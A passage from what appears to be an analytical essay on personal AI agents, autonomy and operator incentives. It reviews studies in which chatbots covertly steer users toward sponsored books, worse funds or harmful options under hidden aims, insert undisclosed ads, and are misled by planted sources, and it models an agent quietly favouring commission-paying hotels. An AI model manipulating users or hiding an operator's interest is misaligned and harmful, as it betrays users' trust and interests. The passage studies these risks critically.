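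This cost them about 70 pence per decision. Overconfidence explained only a small part of it, and participants estimated quite accurately how often they had delegated wisely, so they seem to have known they were paying for control. On average, an algorithm had to be worth about £8 to them before they were as likely to use it as to guess.

Not everyone prefers to choose for themselves. In *Choosing (not) to choose*, Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026) gave each of their 1,422 participants two lotteries that the person liked equally, so it made no practical difference who chose. They then measured how much each person would pay to choose between them instead of letting someone else do it. Of the participants, 53.8% would pay to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% would pay to avoid choosing. When the alternative was a coin toss instead of another person, the average amount people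 would pay to choose fell by half. People may therefore mind losing a decision less when no other person makes it.

Two experiments by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, had similar results. Participants who could delegate hiring decisions and forecasts to an AI agent or a person delegated too little to both, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to use the AI. Willingness to delegate also depends on what the AI does. In a study of lottery choices summarised in TWI's *trust in interactions with ai systems*, most people happily delegated to an algorithm that maximised their expected winnings. Clearly fewer delegated to one that tried to predict what they would choose, which is closer to what a personal agent does.

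Defenders of agents could cite these findings, since people who value their decisions so much seem unlikely to give them away carelessly. But the participants always knew which decision they were giving up and what it would cost. Ruth deliberately connected her accounts and told the agent what it could do alone. Wanting to decide doesn't help her keep the decisions that the agent then makes without her, such as moving Thursday's meeting.

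It may also protect her least when she is undecided. *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency?* (Dykstra, Exley and Niederle, 2022) found that people gave up a decision more readily when they were less sure what they would choose, partly because this let them avoid deciding. For the quarter of people who would pay not to choose, an agent that decides for them gives them what they want. Counting every delegated choice as a loss of autonomy would overrule their own view of how to live.

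### Is an easy way out enough?

Thaler and Sunstein argued that since some choice architecture is unavoidable, its designers may as well help people. They wanted nudges to leave people better off "as judged by themselves", and they held that people keep their freedom of choice if they can easily opt out.

In a 2010 paper quoted in Collins' *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied that this defends freedom but not autonomy. They used "freedom" to mean the alternatives a person can choose, which they agreed nudges hardly affect, and "autonomy" to mean people's "control over their own evaluations and deliberation". An employer who sets up a voluntary pension plan gives workers a new option, while one who enrols them unless they object pushes them towards an option by means other than giving reasons. Hausman and Welch held that such a push diminishes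 workers' autonomy, because their actions then reflect the employer's tactics as well as their own judgement.

The claim that choice architecture is unavoidable is more convincing for some nudges than for others. Ruth's agent has to mention one internet offer first, but if she fails to answer, it could ask again or let her contract lapse into a monthly one instead of renewing it. The hurricane experiment included a group that had no preset and had to choose. But asking takes the user's time and effort, and an agent that made her settle every detail of every task would be of little use to her.

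The experiments support Thaler and Sunstein's claim that people can easily refuse a visible preset. More than half of the people whose preset was to donate kept their 20 cents, and nearly nine in ten students who saw the €8 preset gave some other amount. But these people saw the preset and could reject it in seconds. An agent's preset may take effect while its user is asleep, and reversing it may mean writing to a colleague or calling an internet company. How easy it is to opt out therefore has to be measured for each product, and the law or the operator can make it easier or harder.

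Hausman and Welch's argument also depends on whether a nudge bypasses a person's reasoning. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that people can reason well while being nudged. Many of the mental shortcuts that nudges rely on are sensible rules, and people can drop them when they see a better way to decide. If Ruth usually finds that the first offer on her agent's list is the best, picking the first one is a reasonable way to save time. Parmer also warns that a designer can use these good habits to lead people to the designer's own ends. Ruth's rule works only if the agent ranks offers by what is good for her. If a sponsor buys the top place, she will reason as before and end up with a worse contract.

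### Does the choice fit the person's values?

The study of advance directives is one of the few that allow nudged choices to be compared with people's own aims. Besides deciding on the five treatments, participants stated their overall goal for their care. Around four in five chose comfort over a longer life, and the presets did not change this. Yet among people who had received no warning, those with the life-prolonging preset accepted the specific treatments 42% of the time, compared with 24% for those with the comfort preset. Some of them may have accepted treatments that conflicted with the goal they had just stated, but the figures don't prove this, because they are averages and a person who wants comfort can still have good reasons to accept dialysis. The results do suggest that presets influence specific decisions more than they influence settled goals.

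Loewenstein and colleagues then told the people who had not been warned that their forms had contained presets, and asked them to complete the form again without one. The gap between the groups shrank from about 17 points to 11. The remaining gap may not mean that people accepted that much of the influence once they knew about it. They may have repeated their first answers to be consistent, or the preset may have changed how they thought about the treatments. Either way, the preset would have influenced their second answers too. Dworkin's requirement that reflection itself be free of manipulation is hard to meet when an earlier nudge has already shaped that reflection.

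Measures of felt autonomy are even less useful for settling the question, because the hidden influence that critics fear would leave the ratings high. In the hurricane experiment, ratings were close to 8 out of 9 for every group, including the people whose form pushed them towards keeping the money. Michaelsen and colleagues recognise that people tend to see their actions as their own unless something strongly suggests otherwise. They reply that people should be the judges of their own autonomy, and that even participants who had read and understood the disclosure rated their autonomy as highly as the rest.

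The second reply is better than the first, but it is incomplete. These participants knew that the preset influenced people in general, but they couldn't know whether it had changed their own decision. In the full experiment, roughly 18 of every 100 people would have donated under one preset but not the other. People can't report the effect of an influence if they don't know what they would have done without it. The ratings are still useful evidence against the claim that nudged people feel bullied, but they can't show that a nudge has left someone's autonomy intact.

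The experiments were also short. Most tested one nudge once, with five minutes or 20 cents at stake. An agent could repeat the same preset every day for years. Its user might begin to feel pushed and complain, or get so used to the preset that she stopped thinking of it as a choice. Neither outcome would show up in an online survey that lasts a few minutes.

### Boosting

Some psychologists think the dispute over nudging overlooks a better kind of help. In *Nudging and Boosting* (2017), Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff proposed "boosts", which improve people's competence to make their own choices. A boost needs the person's cooperation, since learning a skill requires taking part. It should also keep working after the help ends, whereas a preset usually stops working once it is removed.

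Suppose one internet company offers Ruth service at $40 a month for six months and $65 a month for the next 18, while another offers it at $55 throughout. An agent that nudged her would put the second offer at the top of the list. An agent that boosted her would show her how to add up the two-year cost of each offer, which is $1,410 for the first and $1,320 for the second. She could then do the sum herself the next time a salesman quoted her a low opening price.

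Some evidence suggests that such training lasts. In *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001), Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer taught people to interpret evidence such as a positive medical test by converting percentages into numbers of people. People taught this way improved more immediately after training than those taught the standard formula, and they retained more of what they had learned.

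Boosts answer Hausman and Welch's objection better than presets do, because they strengthen a person's control over how she evaluates her options. But they take time and effort, and Ruth got an agent partly to save both. She can't become an expert in broadband, insurance and tax, and a skill helps little with decisions she never looks at. An operator could also teach selectively, for example by showing her how to compare prices but not how to check whether a supplier has paid for its place on the list.

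Samuli Reijula and Ralph Hertwig describe a compromise in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect* (2022). People can learn how nudges work and then use them on themselves, for instance by keeping sweets out of sight. Ruth could tell her agent never to propose a purchase after eleven at night, or to let contracts lapse unless she renews them. These presets would steer her as effectively as the operator's, but towards aims she had chosen. To set them, she would need to know which presets her agent already uses and be able to change them.

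## Can an assistant steer people through conversation?

If Ruth skips the internet offer at the top of a comparison website, the site can do little but show it again. Her agent can ask what she dislikes about it. If she says two years is a long contract, the agent can point out that the price won't rise in that time, or that she has lived at the same address since 2019. In experiments since 2024, conversations like this have often moved people's choices and opinions much further than a typical nudge does. But nearly all the experiments tested an unfamiliar chatbot on a decision that mattered little, and few checked whether the effect lasted.

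### What conversation adds to a nudge

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) compares chatbots with advertisements and rankings. A ranking can draw on a customer's past purchases, but it can't respond to her while she is choosing. A chatbot can adapt to what she says, ask what she needs, suggest an extra product to meet that need, and give her reasons to buy when she hesitates. In the paper's invented example, a customer asks for a leather bag. The assistant interests her in a more expensive fabric one, learns she carries a laptop, and sells her a matching sleeve after she has twice said she wants only the bag.

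A personal agent can also use its memory and its user's trust to steer them. A shop's chatbot has little information about Ruth, but her agent has notes on her budget and recently found that she could claim back $300 on her television. An agent can gain trust through useful work like this, or through sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering its user.

Werner and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 subtly promoted one of two products. They instructed it not to lie, and participants did not have to pay for what they chose. About 36% of participants would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. About 39% did not notice the steering, but noticing it gave the others little protection, since the assistant influenced them too.

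### Selling books by conversation

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) provide the clearest comparison between conversation and an ordinary digital nudge in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book, which they expected to receive, from a catalogue of more than 5,000. The software secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used a search engine, and others talked to one of five AI models.

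| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Average accuracy at naming the sponsored books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
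| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Neither putting sponsored books first nor replacing the search engine with a chatbot had much effect. Instructing the chatbot to persuade people raised the share who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. That is more than twice the effect of the mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, although the tasks were very different.

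The chatbots did much of this by making the alternatives sound less appealing. They attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. People chose sponsored books more often in conversations with more of these tactics. Because the models chose their own tactics, this doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices, but it suggests that an agent could show Ruth every internet offer and still give her little reason to want most of them.

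The labels made no statistically significant difference. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw which books had sponsors but did not connect this with the chatbot's arguments.

Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. The researchers see this as a sign that the chatbots had produced real conviction. But about two thirds of participants gave up their book for $1 when the average catalogue price was $7.40, so many of them can't have cared much which book they chose.

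The researchers then revealed which books had been sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. This comes close to testing whether people endorse an influence once they know about it, and most people who had kept their book chose to keep it again. But the chatbot's praise may still have influenced them, and nobody had given them a fair description of the other books.

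### Assistants with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant could talk people into options that were bad for them. Each of the 233 participants worked through three imaginary situations. Some participants made consumer choices, picking a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medicine and an online clothes shop. The others faced emotional problems, which were low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

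Each situation came with a prewritten request for advice and four possible answers, one good and three harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that might not exist, one that was over budget, and one with a low initial price but a costly subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

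The assistants all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and received the participant's scores on a personality test. The researchers told one version to give unbiased help. They gave a second version a hidden aim, expressed as points: 100 for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options, and none for the good option. A third version had the same aim and a list of manipulative tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

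| Change in preferred option | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and list of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful changes in purchases, 62.3% with the assistant that had a hidden aim and 35.8% with the neutral one, but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

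The list of tactics added almost nothing because GPT-4o could find ways to pursue the aim without it. An operator could therefore end up with a manipulative agent just by giving it a goal that conflicts with the user's interests.

Few people objected. Of those who discussed purchases with the second assistant, 87% called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. When the researchers asked for general impressions, 13% mentioned an ulterior motive, rising to 29% among those whose assistant had the list of tactics. More might have mentioned one if asked directly.

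The experiment probably overstates how much harm an assistant with a hidden aim does. Every participant had an assistant, so the gap between the groups combines the harm done by the manipulative assistants with the help given by the neutral one. The changes counted as harmful also include switches from one harmful option to another. Participants were judging products without brand names for an imaginary person, so a bad choice had no consequences for them.

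A newer experiment avoids some of these problems by using a choice with a clear right answer. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), participants chose between two index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as effective when the researchers presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Human advisers with a financial incentive had less influence than the chatbot.

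An agent can also mislead its user if somebody else has misled the agent. *The Illusion of Choice* tested assistants that drew on planted false sources and had instructions to slant what they found. These assistants lowered the accuracy of people's decisions by up to 50 percentage points, and accuracy fell by up to 28 points when AI agents made the decisions on people's behalf. If Ruth lets her agent pick an internet provider, a website written to deceive agents could lead it to the wrong one, even if the agent's operator is honest.

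### Advertisements inside answers

Several AI products already carry advertisements, including Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Rufus, according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something* (2026). In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested advertisements that a chatbot works into its answers, which are harder to spot. The researchers asked 179 Americans to use the chatbot for half an hour on tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, and told them they were assessing its personality.

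Their software guessed each person's age, interests and character from the conversation. It then picked a product related to the topic and instructed the model to mention it. One group got answers without advertisements, another got answers with unlabelled advertisements, and a third saw a small "Sponsored" link under each answer that contained an advertisement. Each group was split between GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5.

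Between 67% and 88% of the people who received advertisements, depending on the group, noticed products or brands, but many took them for ordinary suggestions. About half of those shown the "Sponsored" link did not notice it, and only four people clicked on it. Others asked the chatbot itself, and one participant complained that it had denied being paid to advertise.

Participants rated GPT-4o's answers as more credible and helpful with unlabelled advertisements than without any. But when another AI model graded the chatbot's work on a standard set of tasks, the version with advertisements scored lower in every category. Some participants mistook the advertisers' links for references, and one found an advertisement for the design program Canva in the middle of a cover letter. People who saw the "Sponsored" link trusted the chatbot less.

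Tang and colleagues did not measure what anybody bought or chose. Twenty-seven people asked the chatbot about an advertised product, and 21 planned to follow its suggestions, but those 21 include some who had seen no advertisements. The ratings are also imprecise because only about 30 people used each version. Two of the researchers conclude in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) that companies could easily use chatbots for covert advertising that manipulates people. Their experiment supports the claim that such advertising can be covert, but the evidence that it changes choices comes from the book experiment.

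### How far political opinions move

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested political persuasion on far more people. In the study, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 issues with one of 19 AI models, rating their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after. In one comparison, a model told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved participants 8.3 points further than a control group, while a model told to supply facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points further. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which supports the idea that the exchange itself adds to the persuasion.

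Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. Some models received the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and the researchers trained others on details such as age and political party. On open models, training a model to pick the replies most likely to change someone's mind worked better, adding 2.3 points.

These results weaken the claim that an agent could control its user because it knows her so well. But a few facts about age and politics reveal much less about a person than years of email. In the book experiment, the chatbots tailored their arguments to what each person said, and people chose a sponsored book more often in conversations with more tailoring. Nobody has measured how much more persuasive an agent would be if it remembered, for example, that Ruth quarrelled with her sister last week.

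By 2026, AI models could be more persuasive than trained people in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched AI models against opponents who included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than that.

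The advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, the models did no better than debaters who had trained against them. Ruth's agent has no such limit, but it sends her short texts because long ones would annoy her.

Most of the effect faded. Hackenburg and Tappin's team had found that 36% to 42% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters, the researchers contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months later and found that the effect of talking to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of talking to a person was no longer detectable.

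### From opinions to actions

An operator usually wants its users to act, and changing their opinions may not be enough. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked British adults to sign real petitions, which meant giving their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another.

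The models that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Supplying facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight ways to get people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. An agent may therefore have the most success getting people to act on inclinations they already have. It could help Ruth donate to a charity she admires, or get her to buy shoes she had half wanted.

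The team that had tested the debaters found a similar result in an experiment where participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and talking to AI raised it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was still detectable. That wouldn't matter to someone making a single sale, because they would already have been paid.

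### Suggestions while people write

An agent can influence its user's opinions by drafting what they write, even if it never argues for a view. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and consistently favoured one side. Independent judges confirmed that these people's posts leaned towards the assistant's side. The opinions they gave in a survey afterwards leaned the same way.

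Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues extended the result to other issues, including the death penalty and fracking, in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*. In two experiments with 2,582 people, opinions again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants did not realise the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The suggestions shifted opinions more than reading similar arguments did. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove its influence.

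One possible explanation is that people who accept a suggested sentence come to regard its opinion as their own. If so, a personal agent could often influence its user's opinions, because it drafts replies all day. Most of Ruth's messages are about meetings and rotas, which involve few opinions. The risk is greater when she asks it to answer a friend who wants to know what she thinks about a strike, or whether she is happy in her job.

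### Persuasion that respects autonomy

Changing someone's opinion doesn't by itself harm their autonomy, since Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum don't define open persuasion as manipulation. If Ruth's agent tells her truthfully that another contract would save her $360 over two years and she switches, she has more control over her choice than before. In the experiments, one chatbot similarly led more people to the better fund, and the neutral assistant moved many people towards the good option. Facts were also effective at changing opinions, which counts against the idea that AI persuades mainly by exploiting weaknesses.

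The facts would have to be true, however, and persuasion doesn't seem to depend on that. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the contest with the debaters, the number of claims a persuader made predicted its success better than the number of accurate ones. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to suspect their partner of lying, and people felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the people they competed with, but others were much less accurate.

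True statements can also mislead if someone selects them for their effect. The chatbots that sold books rarely invented anything outright, but they praised the sponsored books and warned people about the others. This fits Klenk's account of manipulation well, because an assistant told only to persuade is careless about whether the person sees her reasons clearly. An assistant told to inform might make many of the same points and add the opposing ones. Ruth could test for this by asking her agent to argue for the offer it ranked second, although the book experiment suggests that few people would suspect they needed to.

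### Why real users may be harder to steer

Most of these decisions involved small sums, imaginary purchases or a signature. People may check more carefully before signing a two-year contract, but they may also rely more on advice, because important decisions are often complicated. Researchers also paid participants to talk with a chatbot, for a median of 14 minutes in the contest with the debaters. Few people would spend that long discussing a policy with a stranger's software. An agent can get attention more easily because its user already reads its messages, but the user spends only a few seconds on each one.

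Consumers reject about six in ten products suggested by AI shopping assistants, according to the Scripps News story *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026). The story's summary credits the figure only to "new research". The figure suggests that shoppers judge for themselves and that many recommendations are poor.

An assistant can still steer people strongly when they reject most of its suggestions. Someone who looks at five recommended kettles and buys one has rejected 80% of them, but the assistant chose which five she considered. If Ruth's agent made 20 suggestions a day and she rejected 12, she would still accept eight a day, or nearly 3,000 a year. To detect steering, a researcher would have to change which products the assistant promoted and see whether people bought more of them.

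### Months with one trusted agent

No experiment has followed people who took advice for months from one agent that knew them and had earned their trust. The effect of a single conversation fades, but that doesn't settle how much an agent could change someone's opinion over time, because it can return to a subject. Suppose a conversation moves Ruth's opinion by ten points and 40% of the shift remains a month later. If the agent raised the subject every month with the same effect, the total shift would eventually alternate between about 17 points just after each conversation and about seven just before the next.

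This calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. Ruth might begin to suspect a motive or tire of the subject, much as HeartSteps users responded less to its suggestions over time. She might also trust the agent more each time it saved her money, and stop checking. Hackenburg and Wagner's team note that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, but everyone in their experiments talked to strangers.

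The experiments also ended when the user made a decision, but an agent can carry out that decision immediately. If a chatbot persuades Ruth to change her internet provider, she still has to fill in the forms, and may reconsider while doing so. Her agent could complete the switch as soon as she agreed.

A six-month trial like the one for presets could test repeated persuasion. It would use pairs of products or charities that are equally good for the user, so that steering her towards one would do little harm. Half of the agents, chosen at random, would promote the first option in each pair, and the rest would promote the second. Researchers could then tell all the participants about the steering and record which choices they reversed. An operator could run most of this test on its own users without their noticing.

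## Whose interests does a personal agent serve?

The chatbots that talked people into sponsored books and worse funds were following researchers' instructions. A real operator may have more to gain by helping Ruth than by steering her, and an agent that helps her could also protect her from steering by other companies. How far she can rely on this depends on who pays the operator and how well the agent handles the tactics of the shops it visits.

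### The agent as protector

Companies have long had more patience than their customers. An internet provider can raise Ruth's price with one email. To challenge the increase, she has to read her contract, look up other offers and wait on hold, and many people decide that saving $15 a month isn't worth an afternoon. An agent can do most of that work. It can compare forty offers, find the clause on what happens after month six, and send a third reminder about a refund.

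In *Your agent, whose interests?*, the technology writer Azhar (2026) reports that Azhar's own agent, which runs on OpenClaw, arranged a refund for a faulty headphone cable and complained to a hotel that had locked Azhar in a room. Azhar also describes a Muse user who asked for compensation for a delayed Delta flight and had $250 of credit five minutes later. According to 钛媒体's *Meta已经想清楚Muse靠什么赚钱* (2026), at Meta's September conference Alexandr Wang, who leads the company's AI work, showed Muse negotiating down an insurance bill. Enthusiasts and Meta picked these stories, and nobody has published a count of the claims that failed. Still, a user can easily check a refund by seeing whether the money arrived.

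An agent should also resist some dark patterns. The extra screens and embarrassing refusal buttons that Luguri and Strahilevitz tested work on people who are tired, hurried or ashamed. If Ruth has told her agent to refuse an offer, it can click through five more screens with almost no effort from her. That protects her autonomy as well as her money, because the agent carries out the choice she had already made.

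Some sellers have reason to fear this. Battelle (2026), in *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, points out that agents ignore advertisements designed for human eyes and are very good at finding low prices. Amazon blocked Muse from its site within weeks of the launch. Azhar attributes the decision to Amazon's advertisements, mostly sponsored listings, which brought in $68 billion last year. But Amazon has long blocked bots. It also has its own agent, Buy for Me, which shops at other retailers, so it may object mainly to other companies' shopping agents.

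The block also weakens the protection, because an agent can't compare prices at a shop it can't access. Battelle expects Amazon and Meta to eventually share the profits from giving Muse access. Muse could then search more shops, but Meta, its operator, would have a deal with the largest of them. Wenger (2026) argues in *The Right to be Represented by an Agent* that people should instead have a right to send an agent in their place, which would make access depend less on such deals.

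### How operators earn their money

Most people use Muse for free, with a weekly allowance of about 100 million tokens, the word fragments companies use to measure a model's work. Heavy users can buy more for $20 or $100 a month. 钛媒体 reports that Meta expects most users to stay on the free version, so the company needs money from someone else.

Meta plans to make money from Muse by charging sellers. Zuckerberg said in a conference speech that Meta expected to profit over time by "taking a small fee from transactions" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Muse's mission*). On 21 October he told investors that businesses would pay the fee when Muse helped them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He also expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase'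 with Muse*). Walmart, Best Buy, Sephora, Expedia and Shopify, which hosts many small shops, have signed up as partners. As of late October, Meta had not announced the rate, which merchants it would charge or when the fee would start.

Loosemore (2026), in *Here be dragons*, puts the average Muse purchase at $200. At a hypothetical fee of 3%, Meta would earn $6 on each purchase, and a user who bought three or four things a month would bring in about as much as a $20 subscriber. Loosemore reports that each user requires a lot of computing, and that Meta won't fully expand Muse until it is ten times more cost-efficient. Until then, Meta has a strong reason to want more purchases per user.

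OpenAI charges its users instead, since Dots come only with paid ChatGPT plans. On 13 November the company added a way for Dots to pay shops, at first only for Americans on its Pro plan. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that the agent never receives the user's card details and each purchase requires a security check. According to Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026), OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now, though CNBC has reported that they could eventually become a new source of income.

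OpenAI's plans point towards more shopping. Chaya Nayak, who leads its work on payments, told CNBC that when people find something they are excited to buy, the company wants to "get them through to that endpoint" (Inquisitr, *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users*, 2026). Altman has told reporters to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday" (*OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*, 2026). Few of those billions would pay $20 a month, so OpenAI would probably need money from advertisers or sellers to serve them.

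An operator that charges a subscription still has interests that differ from its user's. With a flat fee, every search costs the operator money, so it earns more from an agent that checks five shops than from one that checks fifty. It also benefits if users find it hard to leave. But it has no stake in which internet provider Ruth chooses, and for many of her decisions that matters more than these conflicts.

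Other agents are funded differently. Azhar notes that Apple, which redesigned its assistant Siri as an agent in September, sells expensive devices and so has little need for referral fees from travel sites. Amazon, which has its own shopping agents, sells both goods and places in its search results. People who run OpenClaw usually pay a company for the language model, and shops don't have to pay anyone.

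### Meta's promise about advertising

Advertising provides over 95% of Meta's revenue, so its promises about Muse drew attention. At the launch, Meta said Muse contained no advertisements and users' conversations would stay out of its advertising systems. Wang went further in an October interview with the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, saying Meta had no plans to put advertisements in Muse, according to 李's *高管揭示Meta AI订阅变现新路*.

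Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*, calls Meta's promise about conversations "a policy rather than a property of the system". Muse keeps users' data on Meta's computers, and Meta could change the policy. Meta also announced a confidential version, due later in 2026, that would prevent it from seeing what happens in a user's workspace. In the ordinary version, Meta can train its models on users' interactions unless they opt out. Battelle doubts that Muse will stay free of advertisements and alludes to WhatsApp, which had no advertisements for years before Meta added them.

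Reece thinks a transaction fee could be better than advertising. A social network that sells advertisements earns more the longer people scroll. A fee gives Meta no reason to keep Ruth looking at her phone, but it does give Meta a reason to get her to buy things. A sample message in Meta's promotional picture for Muse reads "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" A busy parent may be grateful for that message, and Meta would earn a fee if she agreed.

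Zuckerberg presents the fee as proof that Meta and its users share interests, because he believes Muse will make users money. Both sides do benefit if Ruth was going to buy a television anyway and the agent finds her a cheaper one. But their interests diverge when the best advice is to keep the old television, or to claim $300 back on the new one, because neither earns Meta a fee. The promise about advertising doesn't solve this, since Meta could keep Ruth's conversations from its advertisers and still let its fees influence what Muse recommends.

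### Three hotels

Azhar has particular travel habits, such as buying flights directly from the airline, and asks how Expedia's payments to Meta will affect them. "The butler's loyalty can't be in two places," Azhar argues, and predicts that it will go to whoever pays. Simple arithmetic shows how that could happen without the agent making an obviously bad recommendation.

Suppose Ruth asks her agent to book a hotel, and three have rooms. After subtracting the price, a stay is worth $100 to her at the first hotel, $95 at the second and $80 at the third. The first hotel pays the agent's operator no commission, the second pays $10 and the third pays $12. The agent scores each hotel as its net value to Ruth plus the commission multiplied by some weight, and books the one with the highest score.

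| Weight on the commission | First hotel's score | Second hotel's score | Third hotel's score | Agent books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 80 | First |
| 0.4 | 100 | 99 | 84.8 | First |
| 0.6 | 100 | 101 | 87.2 | Second |
| 1 | 100 | 105 | 92 | Second |
| 8 | 100 | 175 | 176 | Third |

The second hotel is worth $5 less to Ruth than the first but pays a $10 commission, so the agent prefers it to the first once the weight on commission passes 0.5. The third hotel pays the most, but the agent picks it only if the weight exceeds 7.5. A moderately biased agent therefore sends Ruth to a good hotel that pays a commission instead of a slightly better one that doesn't.

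Ruth loses $5 without noticing. She enjoys her stay and rates the agent highly. A security check before payment wouldn't help, because it would show her only the second hotel and its price, and she would need to know about the first to notice the loss. If this happened with one purchase a week, she would lose $260 a year and the operator would collect $520.

Commissions don't have to harm the user. At a weight of 1, the agent counts the operator's dollars the same as Ruth's, and the second hotel produces the largest total. If the operator passed $6 of its commission on to her, she would be a dollar better off than at the first hotel, and the operator would still keep $4. The operator harms her by keeping the whole commission and letting her believe the agent considered only her interests.

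If the operator keeps testing versions of its agent and adopting whichever earns more, it will end up with one that favors hotels that pay the operator, even if no employee chooses the weight. This happens because few people can tell a $95 stay from a $100 one.

Defenders reply that an operator would not risk losing a customer over $10, but that depends on what the customer might find out. If Ruth will bring in $500 in future fees, the operator gains by taking the $10 commission unless it raises the chance of her leaving by more than two percentage points. She is unlikely to leave over a hotel she has never heard of. The risk would be much greater if journalists could compare the agent's choices with the alternatives, or if a law required the operator to disclose its commissions.

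Charging every seller the same amount would remove part of the problem. If all three hotels paid $10, the first would have the highest score at any weight. But suppose Ruth could also stay with her sister, which would be worth $102 to her and earn the operator nothing. The agent would still recommend the first hotel if the weight exceeded 0.2. A percentage fee would also favour expensive purchases, since 5% of a $300 room is twice 5% of a $150 one.

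A researcher could measure the weight by giving an agent the same request many times and changing only the second hotel's commission. An agent that switched at $10 would have a weight of 0.5, and one that switched at $50 would have a weight of 0.1. The researcher would need help from the operator or some hotels to vary the commissions. Until someone runs such a test on Muse, the case against it rests on what Meta stands to gain. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) uses the term "agent advocates" for agents that act in the interests of users instead of platforms. In the hotel example, an advocate would have a weight of zero.

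### Prices set for one customer

An agent could choose the right hotel and still cost Ruth money if the hotel learned how much she was willing to pay. In the Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends*, Ben Winters calls agents "a dream scenario for surveillance pricing", which means using data about a person to set the price they pay. He objects that agents get more data, trust and access, with even less responsibility.

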